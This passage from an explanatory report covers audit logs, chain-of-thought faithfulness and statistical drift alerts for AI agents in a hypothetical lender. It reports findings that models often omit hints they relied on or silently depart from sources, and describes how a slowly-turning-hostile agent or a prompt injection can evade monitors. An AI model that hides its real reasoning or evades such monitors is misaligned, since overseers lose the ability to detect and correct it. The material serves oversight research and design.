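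Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, proves a completeness property for the PunkGo logging system, but only for actions that pass the permission check and fit the agent's resource budget. In one test, all 15 permitted actions produced records and five forbidden ones produced none. Zhang describes leaving out rejected actions as a deliberate choice that an operator can change. A lender should change it, because event 6 would otherwise be missing from the log. For programs that the agent runs itself, PunkGo also records whatever the agent reports, without checking that the output exists.

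### The reconstruction theorem

Guda and colleagues went further than a list of fields and defined when a log is good enough. They model a case $c$ as a chain of events $E(c) = \langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$ and call it compliant if five conditions, or invariants, all hold:

- **$C_1$, continuity:** every event carries the case identifier $c$, and the sequence has no gaps.
- **$C_2$, least privilege:** every tool call uses a capability allowed for that agent's role and workflow.
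- **$C_3$, current policy:** every policy retrieved was approved, and in effect at that time.
- **$C_4$, redaction:** every model call received only redacted fields, with no personal data.
- **$C_5$, reconstruction:** the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision are all recoverable from the chain.

Written out, the condition on policies is

$$C_3(c):\quad \forall e \in E_P(c),\ \ \mathrm{approved}(p_e) \wedge \mathrm{effective}(p_e, t_e),$$

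where $E_P(c)$ is the set of policy retrievals, $p_e$ the policy retrieved and $t_e$ the time.

The *reconstruction gate* is a program that runs after the agent has decided but before the decision takes effect. It fetches all events filed under the case identifier, looks for gaps and missing parts, tests the invariants, and returns COMPLETE, INCOMPLETE or FAILED. Anything except COMPLETE sends the case to a person. The theorem is that, if every tool call and model call goes through the controls,

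$$\mathrm{gate}(c) = \mathrm{COMPLETE} \iff C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge C_3 \wedge C_4 \wedge C_5.$$

Much of this follows from the definitions, since the gate tests the invariants just before it returns COMPLETE and so cannot pass a case that breaks one. The converse also requires that the earlier checks never reject a compliant case, and the published proof is a little loose on this point. The gate rejects any case with no policy event, and the proof relies on $C_3$ to exclude such cases. But $C_3$ is a statement about all policy events, so it holds trivially when there are none. The theorem holds only because $C_5$ requires a recoverable policy. The gate also rejects cases without a tool call, which the proof handles by assuming that every workflow makes at least one.

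The theorem is best read as a check that a program matches its specification. Engineers can still use it to determine which data the log needs for an automatic test, which requires only the case identifier. With an index on that identifier, auditing case A-2071 means reading eight events, even if the lender has accumulated 600,000 over Regulation B's 25-month retention period.

The harder questions are in the five assumptions:

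- **Mediation.** No tool or model call bypasses the controls. Guda and colleagues call a bypass the dominant practical failure.
- **A complete format.** Events include every field that the gate tests.
- **Correct answers from other systems.** The permission service, the policy store's status labels and the detector of personal data are all right.
- **Location.** The redaction software runs inside the region where the data must stay.
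- **An intact ledger.** Nobody can delete or rewrite events.

A variant of case A-2071 shows how much depends on the correct answers. The logged run would not reach the gate, because the published workflow sends a case straight to a person after a refused tool call such as event 6. Suppose instead that the agent never makes that call, and that the lender redacts the model's inputs and logs the redaction. If the policy store still lists version 4 as approved and in effect, $C_3$ appears to hold, the gate returns COMPLETE, and the applicant gets a letter asking for a document that the lender no longer requires. In the deployment behind the theorem, the superseded policy stayed in use because its replacement was waiting for sign-off. Guda and colleagues propose treating the arrival of an unapproved successor as a warning and sending affected cases to a person. For the same reason, the lender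 should take "policy in force" from the compliance team's own register. If it copies the value from the store that the agent searches, both fields will show version 4.

Even if all five assumptions hold, a reconstructable decision may be wrong. An agent that misreads a joint account, as in the earlier example, may have used permitted tools, the current policy and redacted data. The log preserves every step, so the case passes. Guda and colleagues state this limit and describe a further audit check, which compares the factors in the log with those the applied policy calls for. This check would catch a refusal with no basis in the policy, for instance after a *prompt injection*, where text hidden in a document acts on the model as an instruction. It would not catch the joint account error, because the agent applied the right rule to a wrong fact.

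### Recording before or after the action

A crash between an agent's action and its log entry leaves an action with no record if the agent acts first, or a record of an action that may never have happened if it logs first. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues formally that a system that confirms a decision before the record is in durable storage cannot guarantee that the record survives a crash. The argument is short and hard to dispute, but plenty of logging software still writes records in the background, after the decision has been confirmed.

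Shaw studied a design in which a separate service decides whether each tool call may run. The service commits its decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. After an error, the agent's software either refuses the call ("fail closed") or runs it and writes a marker that the call ran without a decision ("fail open").

The experiment introduced 13 kinds of fault in the database, network, storage and other components, with five runs of each and five runs without a fault. Clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. A checker outside the service compared each decision with the chain and found none missing or duplicated. In a separate test of 17,810 calls through the real client software, no fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission. Shaw built both the system and the checker, and everything ran on one laptop, so independent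 replication would help. The tests did not include a power failure or a dishonest operator.

The faults did produce the opposite error. The service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second limit, by which time a fail-closed client would already have refused the call. An "allowed" entry in such a log therefore doesn't show that the action was carried out. The simplest remedy is to record both the permission and the completion. The workflow of Guda and colleagues logs one entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes, so a crash in between leaves a start entry with no matching finish entry.

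Waiting for durable storage has a measurable cost, though the figures below come from different machines and workloads and do not support a ranking.

| Design | Before the action proceeds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw | The database has committed the decision | About 45% of server time at low load; a median of 58.5 decisions a second per customer organisation |
| Beshane, durable mode | The disk has confirmed the record | 16 ms median delay; about 242 requests a second |
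| Beshane, buffered mode | The record is in memory, and a signed receipt marks it as not durable | 0.14 ms median delay; 27,193 requests a second |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | No guarantee that every action reaches the log | 0.05 ms median delay; 512 bytes an event |
| Zhang | PunkGo commits the event, but the agent runs programs first and reports afterwards | 0.7 to 1.3 ms median delay; about 400 actions a second |

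Logging is fast enough for the hypothetical lender. Shaw's slowest repetition recorded 19.4 decisions a second within the study's limit on delay, enough to record the lender's whole day in under a minute. The main drawback is reduced availability. When Shaw stopped the database for 20 of 75 seconds, the service refused about a quarter of all requests. A lender can usually let an application wait for an hour, but a hospital whose agent renews urgent prescriptions needs a way for staff to take over when the log is down.

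The product Shaw tested fails open by default, so a firm that buys it for the guarantee does not get that guarantee unless it changes the setting.

### When several agents share a decision

So far one agent has handled A-2071. Suppose instead that a coordinating agent assigns the identity check to a second agent and the credit report to a third, which in turn uses a model rented from another company. Solozobov identifies three things that go wrong with the evidence:

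- **The decision spreads out.** It is now a graph of smaller decisions, and no single event contains it.
- **The records scatter.** Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often with no shared identifier, and may discard its working notes when it finishes.
- **Responsibility becomes unclear.** The coordinator had the authority but could not see how its helpers reasoned, while the helpers did the work without knowing the whole case.

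Solozobov rates four kinds of system on six groups of evidence, counting only what each produces without extra logging. Rule engines supply five of the six, mixtures of rules and machine learning three, machine-learning models with human review one, and multi-agent systems none. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and they apply to systems in which agents can delegate freely. Excluding extra logging also makes the test strict, since any firm that takes logging seriously would add some. Even so, the order is plausible, and it supports letting agents gather facts while ordinary rules make the credit decision.

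Under the proposed remedy, each agent records the task it received, the limits on its authority, the rules it checked, the subtasks it passed on and its result, with identifiers that link parent and child. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field for this, which stores the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the event that led to the request, and the scope of the authority. The lender should also store the message passed between the agents, because Li and Wang's bank simulations showed that such summaries can lose most of the relevant facts, and a log of final outputs would not show where a fact disappeared. Guda and colleagues similarly found in production that they had to treat messages between agents, rather than model calls, as the main unit of evidence.

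This works only where the lender can change the software. As Solozobov points out, a customer can't make a commercial model behind an interface expose what it checked. The lender's own duty to the applicant under Regulation B stays the same, but the linked records help the lender find out which component failed and perhaps recover the cost from a supplier.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. This text can help a reviewer understand why a case ended as it did, though it may not fully explain the outcome. For example, if the agent writes that the applicant owes the full balance of a joint account, the reviewer can see how it misread the bureau report, which a list of tool calls would not show.

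But the text is evidence of the reason only if it is *faithful*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. Credit law sets a comparable standard. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reads the rules on refusal letters as requiring this kind of accuracy, since the official interpretation forbids a creditor using a scoring system to leave out any principal reason.

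In the best-known experiments, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models in a 2025 study mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports related problems without them, including reasoning that leaves out important parts of the decision.

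*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is closer to the lender's situation because it tested whether models stick to a source they have been given. In 65% of its traces on sources the study calls opposing, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it typically departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly stayed faithful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are old models now, so the rates may not carry over. The difference between the two failures still matters for a log, because only an argued departure leaves something for a reviewer to find.

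*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real mortgage applications to small open models and compared their reasons for refusal with those the lenders had recorded. The overlap (shared reasons as a fraction of all reasons either side gave) was between 0.21 and 0.40. Low overlap does not prove that the models' reasons were unfaithful, since a model may refuse someone on different grounds from the lender. It is more worrying that some models gave additional reasons when the researchers changed only the neighbourhood, from mostly White to mostly minority, and that most of those reasons were not the lender's. Changing the neighbourhood had a small effect on the overlap, at most about 0.02 on average.

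Recent experiments differ on how much a model's written reasoning affects its behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that some earlier tests exaggerated this effect, because disrupting the format of the text changes a model's behaviour by itself. Compared with neutral filler, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found a much larger effect in an agent that chose between pairs of actions in a simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time. After the model was trained to judge actions, the rate fell to 28.25%.

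Written reasoning can drive an action, to a degree that varies with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. On that view, the written reasoning deserves more weight in a complicated case than in a routine one. It doesn't establish that the answer is correct in either case, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and right answers.

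*Follow the Norm* (2026) defends keeping such explanations even if the model writes them after the decision, on the grounds that holding people accountable has always meant judging the explanations they give. This is a fair argument for auditing an agent's general priorities, but it is much weaker for a refusal letter, where the lender must tell the applicant which factors it actually used.

The lender may not be able to obtain the full text anyway. As of May 2026, OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's newest models returned none by default, according to the survey of providers in *Beyond Training* (2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log, partly because suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. A structured record is a reasonable substitute. *TRACE* (2026) proposes one that lists each claim, the evidence for it, the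 tests made and the verdict. Solozobov warns that a model can fill in such fields with reasons that had no effect on its decision, so a reviewer needs something independent to check them against, such as the output of a rule applied by ordinary software.

Where no such rule exists, the lender can test the stated factor directly. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor identified as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. For A-2071, the lender would add a second proof of address to the file and run the same version of the agent several times, since single runs vary. If the agent still asks for another document, the factor in event 7 was not the whole reason.

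*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when an applicant fails several rules, each sufficient for refusal, correcting any one failure changes nothing. The test would then make all the stated reasons appear irrelevant, although all are true. The lender should therefore log every rule the applicant failed, and vary them together as well as one at a time.

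## Statistical theory of drift alerts

Each decision log explains one case, so the lender can only detect drift by comparing many cases. Suppose its agent has escalated about 20 of 100 cases a day for months, and today it escalates 27. This could be the start of a lasting change or an unusual day, and reading the 27 logs may not show which. A drift alert is a rule for deciding when someone should investigate a difference like this.

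The rule needs a *baseline* (how the agent behaves when nothing is wrong), a *statistic* (a number that grows as recent runs depart from the baseline) and a *threshold* (the value at which someone gets an alert). Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the time of the alert as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \dots, Z_t) > b\},$$

where $Z_t$ is a score for the $t$-th interaction, $W_t$ is the statistic and $b$ is the threshold. So $\tau$ is the first moment at which the statistic exceeds the threshold.

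Raising the alert threshold $b$ reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before a real change triggers an alert. Both are measured as average run lengths. $\mathrm{ARL}_0$ is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $\mathrm{ARL}_1$ is the average time from a change to the alert. A short delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that alerts every day would catch any change within a day, whether or not it can detect drift.

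### Comparing two distributions

Lenders already use the *population stability index* to check whether this month's applicants resemble those a scoring model was built on. It divides a quantity into $k$ bands and compares the baseline share $q_j$ of each band with the current share $P_j$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose the lender applies it to the agent's confidence scores. (Whether those scores mean anything is a separate question.)

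| Confidence band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Third | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Highest | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |

The index is about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Under either version the lender would do nothing, although the top band has lost a quarter of its cases.

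The customary thresholds do not depend on the number of cases or bands. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of bands. With 100 cases a day, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance on about 2% of days with four bands and about a third of days with ten. With 3,000 cases a month and four bands, it would exceed about 0.003 by chance in only one month in 20. A monthly value of 0.06 is therefore almost certainly a real change, even though it is below the customary threshold of 0.1. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods, which is easily possible with narrow bands and small samples.

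Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest alternatives that make the size of a change easier to judge. One takes the largest relative change in any band, here 50% in the lowest. Another is a weighted average of effect sizes,

$$\Gamma = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\,\frac{|P_j - q_j|}{\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}},$$

for which they recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. For the lender's confidence scores, $\Gamma$ is about 0.12. So the same shift passes one customary line and fails another, which is a good reason to look at the bands themselves.

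The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* asks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_q(x) - F_P(x)|.$$

In the example, the two lowest bands together grew from 30% to 40%, so $D = 0.10$. With a known baseline, the usual 5% critical value is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases, so this gap becomes significant at about 185 cases, or two days' work. The standard test assumes independent observations and a continuous distribution (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*), so the lender should run it on the raw scores rather than the bands. It does not suit categories without a natural order, such as reasons for escalation.

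With enough data, the test flags differences too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a p-value of 0.15%. At 100 cases a day, the lender has too little data for most of the week, so the test can miss differences that do matter.

### Watching a rate from day to day

Both measures compare two blocks of data. For a rate that arrives daily, such as escalation, a *control chart* is simpler. It plots each day's value against limits three standard deviations from the baseline. For a baseline rate $p_0$ and $n$ cases a day, the limits are

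$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

For the lender, the limits are $0.20 \pm 3 \times 0.04$, or 8% and 32%. If the daily values follow a normal distribution, a stable process produces a false alarm about once in 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With one observation a day, the lender would get a false alarm about once a year.

Suppose the true rate rises to 26%, which means six more cases for staff every day. The chart raises an alarm only if the agent escalates 33 or more cases in a day, which happens on about 7% of days. Detection therefore takes about two weeks on average. Because the daily counts are independent, the wait can be much longer, and there is about a one-in-ten chance of no alarm for a month. A fall to 12% takes about as long to detect.

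The chart is slow because it forgets each day's result. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess over the baseline instead. In the form given by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, the upward version is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $C_t > h$. Here $x_t$ is the day's value and $\mu_0$ the baseline. Subtracting $k$ pulls the sum towards zero while nothing is wrong, and the best choice of $k$ is half the shift the lender wants to detect. A rise of six cases is 1.5 standard deviations, so $k$ is 0.75 standard deviations, or three cases. Bourazas's table then gives $h = 2.882$ standard deviations, or about 11.5 cases, for one false alarm in 370 days. In practice the lender subtracts 23 from each day's count, never lets the total fall below zero, and alarms when it passes 11.5.

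| Day | Cases escalated | Count minus 23 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 29 | 6 | 16 (alarm) |

None of these days comes near the control chart's limit of 32. The average delay follows from an approximation that Bourazas attributes to Siegmund,

$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}.$$

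With $k = 0.75$ this gives the time between false alarms. After a shift of 1.5, replacing $k$ with $0.75 - 1.5 = -0.75$ gives the delay, about 4.5 days. The control chart looks for falls as well as rises, so a fair comparison uses two CUSUMs with slightly higher thresholds, which takes about five days. That is still roughly a third of the chart's delay at a similar false-alarm rate. (Daily counts are whole numbers and slightly skewed, so all these figures are approximate.)

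A CUSUM also helps date the change. The usual estimate is the day after the sum was last at zero, which is day 1 here. The lender can compare that date with its record of releases.

Rare events need different limits. Suppose the agent attempts a boundary violation in one run out of 200, or 0.5 times a day on average. The three-sigma formula puts the upper limit at 2.6, so three attempts in a day raise an alarm. By chance alone, that happens about once in 70 days rather than once in 370, because such small counts are far from normally distributed. The lower limit is negative, so the chart cannot detect a fall, even if attempts drop to zero because the logging broke. For counts like these, the lender should calculate limits from the Poisson distribution or use Bourazas's version of the CUSUM for that distribution.

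### Many signals and repeated tests

A firm that monitors five signals for each of ten products has 50 charts. If they are independent and each has three-sigma limits, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

$$1 - 0.9973^{50} \approx 0.13,$$

or about one day in eight. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week or so will probably start ignoring them. In practice signals overlap, since a new model can move confidence and escalation together. False alarms then tend to arrive in groups, which means fewer bad days but more alarms on each.

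The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of signals. For one false alarm a year across all 50, each control chart needs limits at about 4.04 standard deviations. The upper limit for escalation then goes from 32% to 36%, and the average delay in detecting the rise to 26% grows from two weeks to about three months. A CUSUM with an equally strict threshold detects it in about eight days. The choice of statistic therefore matters far more with many signals than with one.

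Combining signals into a single average would reduce the number of alarms, but it can also hide a problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied monitors that use language models to score other models' answers. When quality fell mildly on one measure in one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline at any of the three sampling rates tested. A monitor that tracked each topic separately, with thresholds corrected for the number of topics, detected it at all three. The lender has the same reason to monitor thin credit files separately.

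Repeating a test on one signal also produces more false alarms. A 5% significance level applies to a single test, but a dashboard may rerun the test whenever new data arrives. Li did this with a rolling z-test (a standard comparison of averages) and got false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Of the test's 60 supposed detections of a real change, 16 came before the change.

Li's alternative treats monitoring as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it on each new observation. If nothing has changed, the bets do not gain on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the monitor rich:

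$$P(\text{capital ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the betting method raises an alarm when its capital reaches ten times the starting amount, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone checks. This guarantee is stronger than a CUSUM's, which will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. In Li's main data set, the betting method raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. A classical detector with a carefully calibrated threshold also kept false alarms low, but it detected a fairly subtle change in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the betting method.

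### Dependence, seasons and late labels

All the delays and false-alarm rates for the lender assume that daily results are independent. Xie argues that this is the wrong starting point for language models, because earlier interactions affect later ones through memory, user feedback and updated document stores. Xie proposes asking instead whether the behaviour has changed given everything that came before, but offers a framework rather than an experiment. Bourazas reports that with a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 observations produces one in 38.

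A milder problem is that the three-sigma formula assumes the escalation rate stays at exactly 20% and only chance varies the count. Suppose the underlying rate also moves by about three points from day to day, because a marketing campaign brings in a batch of similar applicants. The true standard deviation is then $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ points, and limits of 8% and 32% produce a false alarm about every 60 days instead of every 370. The lender should therefore base its limits on the variation it observed over several healthy weeks.

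Seasonal patterns are easier to handle because they are predictable. If applications that arrive over the weekend are always harder, the lender can compare Mondays with earlier Mondays. More generally, engineers can fit a model that predicts each day's rate from the weekday, the time of month and the previous day's rate, then chart the difference between the predicted and actual rates. Bourazas calls this the residual approach. It needs a long enough history, so a lender with three months of data cannot yet estimate how December differs from other months.

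Late labels (outcomes that arrive long after the decision, such as defaults) limit what any of these charts can cover. Reviewers' verdicts arrive in days, but only for the cases the agent escalated, so a chart of overturned decisions leaves out the 80 cases a day that nobody checked. The lender can fill this gap by sending reviewers a small random sample of those 80. It should also group outcomes by decision date rather than arrival date, and compare loans of the same age. Otherwise recent decisions will look better than older ones because their defaults haven't happened yet.

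Li describes a method that needs fewer labels. A cheap model scores every case, an expensive model scores a sample, and the sample scores are used to correct the cheap model's errors. In a partly simulated test, the method detected a drop in quality at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the expensive model on every case. The lender could use human reviewers instead of the expensive model, but Li did not test this.

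### Baselines that absorb slow change

A firm whose business is changing may prefer to recalculate its baseline from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and recalculated baselines in simulated groups of agents that exchange information. Both use limits $\hat\mu_t \pm k\hat\sigma_t$, where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window. The chart kept raising alarms as the agents learned new facts when the window was fixed, but raised few when it covered the last 200 steps.

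But a moving window also adapts to changes the firm wants to detect. Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate once a window of $w$ steps lies entirely after a lasting shift. The lender therefore has $w$ days to notice the change before it becomes part of the chart's baseline. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness.

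Gradual change may never trigger an alarm if the baseline moves with it. Suppose the lender's escalation rate falls by 0.1 points a day and the baseline is the average of the last 30 days. That average lags the current rate by 15.5 days, so the gap between them is never much more than 1.6 points, while the control limits are 12 points from the baseline. After 80 days the rate has fallen from 20% to 12% without triggering an alarm. A CUSUM with the original fixed baseline, set to detect a fall of six points, would raise an alarm in roughly six weeks.

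Helm and colleagues focused mainly on an agent that deliberately turns hostile slowly. In their simulation, an agent that began giving false answers over 10 steps was easy to detect, but one that did so over 800 steps stayed mostly within the limits. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and catch every slow attacker. Their agents were simple, and they replaced the language model with a formula in the repeated trials to save money, but the argument about moving windows does not depend on either simplification.

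The lender is in a better position than an open network of agents because most of its legitimate changes should come from decisions it has approved. It can keep the baseline fixed and reset it only when someone signs off a new model, policy or product. It should still compare each new baseline with the first one, because a series of small, individually reasonable resets has the same effect as a moving window.

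### Separating the causes

An alert doesn't reveal what changed. Say a fifth of the lender's applicants have thin credit files and the agent escalates 60% of them, along with 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is then 20%. If thin files grow to 32% of applications, the rate becomes

$$0.32 \times 0.60 + 0.68 \times 0.10 = 0.26,$$

although the agent treats each group exactly as before. A new model that escalates more cases in both groups could produce the same 26%.

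Replaying fixed test cases can show whether a change in the escalation rate comes from the agent or from the applicants. The lender keeps a set of old applications with saved results from the bureau and the other services, and regularly runs the current agent on them in a test environment that cannot contact applicants or change records. New applicants cannot affect this set, so a lasting change in its results must come from the agent. The lender can also count how many cases switched. Suppose that out of 200 cases, 16 switch to escalation and four switch away from it. The escalation rate has risen by six percentage points. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Running each case several times is safer.

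Reviewers can drift too. If new staff are stricter, they overturn a larger share of decisions even though the agent has not changed. Li tested a remedy for the equivalent problem with model judges. The current judge rescored one of 200 items with permanent human ratings after every fifth new item. The product under evaluation cannot affect these items, so their scores can change only if the judge changes. The lender could do the same by adding old, settled cases to its reviewers' queue without telling the reviewers.

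| What changed | Fixed applications, rerun | Settled cases, reviewed again | What to check in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of applicants | Same results | Same verdicts | Rates within each group |
| Model or prompt | Different results | Same verdicts | Model and prompt version |
| Tool or data supplier | Different only if the rerun calls the live service | Same verdicts | Tool version; results returned |
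| Policy | Different if the rerun uses the current policy | Different if reviewers apply it too | Policy hash |
| Reviewers | Same results | Different verdicts | Who reviewed the case |

The decision log described earlier does not include two of these entries, the tool version and the reviewer's identity, so the lender should add them.

If several things changed on the same day, the lender cannot separate their effects using version numbers alone. It can rerun the fixed cases with the old prompt and the new model, then with the new prompt and the old model. This comparison works only while the supplier still offers the old model.

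Changes at a data supplier are easy to mistake for changes in the applicants. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider runs credit checks on the whole population for marketing. Every customer's file gains an enquiry, so a model that counts enquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

Li's experiments also show how attribution can fail. The test used two real changes to a judge: a switch from one Gemini model to another, and a stricter scoring prompt. The monitor identified the model switch in all 60 runs on assistants' answers, with a median delay of 498 items (about five days at the lender's volume), and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. The stricter prompt was harder to identify because it lowered scores, as a decline in the product would. With a 300-item wait before attributing a change to the product, the monitor was right in 110 of 120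 runs on answers and all 120 on summaries.

The monitor needed enough fixed items to do this. In a test with a larger, artificial change, Li cut the set to 50 items and rescored one only after every twentieth new item. The monitor then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. For the lender, replaying a handful of test cases once a month could be worse than replaying none, because people would trust the wrong answer. The method also does not separate simultaneous changes. If both alarms fire close together, it attributes the change to the judge, so someone still has to check the product.

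### Stable outputs with different reasons

An agent can keep the same approval rate while approving people for different reasons. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent that consistently approves 73% of applications, but whose reasoning has shifted in a way that someone could exploit. A chart of approvals would not show this shift, and the same limitation applies to every output chart described above.

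Their remedy is to monitor the written reasoning. An embedding model turns each reasoning text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average vector $\mathbf{g}$ over a set of validated runs, which they call the "Golden Path", is the baseline. The drift measure compares it with the average $\mathbf{p}_t$ over the most recent runs:

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{p}_t}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_t\|}.$$

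A value of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction. If the value exceeds a threshold $\delta$, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning. If it exceeds $1.5\,\delta$, or if the first warning stays unresolved too long, the agent goes offline.

The baseline for a high-risk agent uses 500 runs and the recent average only 100, so the recent average is noisier. Calibrating the threshold $\delta$ by splitting the 500 validated runs in half and comparing the halves understates this noise. In a simulation, that method produced false warnings for about 90% of healthy high-risk agents. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 instead fixed the problem. The same mistake is easy to make with any statistic that compares a long baseline with a short recent period.

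With the corrected threshold, the simulation separated ten healthy agents from seven altered ones without error. But it used random vectors in place of a language model's reasoning, and it shifted the altered agents' vectors a long way. Even if none of the 17 agents had changed, the recommended settings would allow about one false warning per monitoring period.

Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision, so they treat it as a proxy. They also note that their calibration assumes independent runs, that an attacker could change the agent's behaviour while keeping the text close to the baseline, and that a new embedding model invalidates the baseline. A new language model also invalidates it, and they would suspend the agent until engineers have built a new baseline. A serious change in 3% of cases barely affects an average, so an alert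 based on one could miss it. Some suppliers do not return the reasoning text.

For a lender that logs the factors behind each decision, it may be enough to track the stability index of the reasons for refusal, which is a simpler measure. Suppose the agent still refuses 27% of applicants, but the main reasons change from 50% income, 30% credit history and 20% identity to 35%, 30% and 35%. The index is about 0.14, above the customary threshold, and the shares show that identity refusals grew. The measure is only as reliable as the logged factors, so it works best where ordinary software applies the credit rules.

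### Tests on real systems

*Agent Drift* (2026) argues that the stability index and similar tools work poorly for agents, because the correct answer is often unknown and behaviour has many dimensions. Researchers have proposed plenty of replacements this year, but most tests were done in conditions very different from the lender's.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) tests a drift detector on real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The detector compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. It reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning it ranked a drifting example above a normal one 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but another language model decided which examples counted as drift, and the detector reads the user's requests rather than the agent's actions. The AUC was also lower than the 0.92 reached on the 100 artificial prompts that Wang used to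 set the alert thresholds. AUC does not measure how many days pass before an alert.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied CUSUM alarms to agents while they worked. It tested four kinds of planted failure, which it describes as deliberately narrow. An earlier collection of more than 1,600 annotated traces contains 14 kinds. Planting failures lets researchers measure detection delay exactly, but planted failures are probably easier to detect than slow, unplanned change.

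*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested detectors for the point within a single answer where a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a trained CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to detect the change in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector. Comparing delays at equal false-alarm rates is the right way to compare detectors, but these results are for single answers, whereas drift is a lasting change across many runs.

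*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simple threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of 18, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 dialogues without drift. The CUSUM failed partly because of a design flaw, since it needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm and the first change came at turn 34. These were dialogues with older models rather than agent runs, but a lender that changes its model should expect to recalibrate its thresholds.

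*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) measures how strongly each message affects the next, which could help reveal information that a pipeline silently drops. The paper states that it has not yet evaluated an alert threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay. Naveed and colleagues found that most evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from non-academic sources and vendors' own claims.

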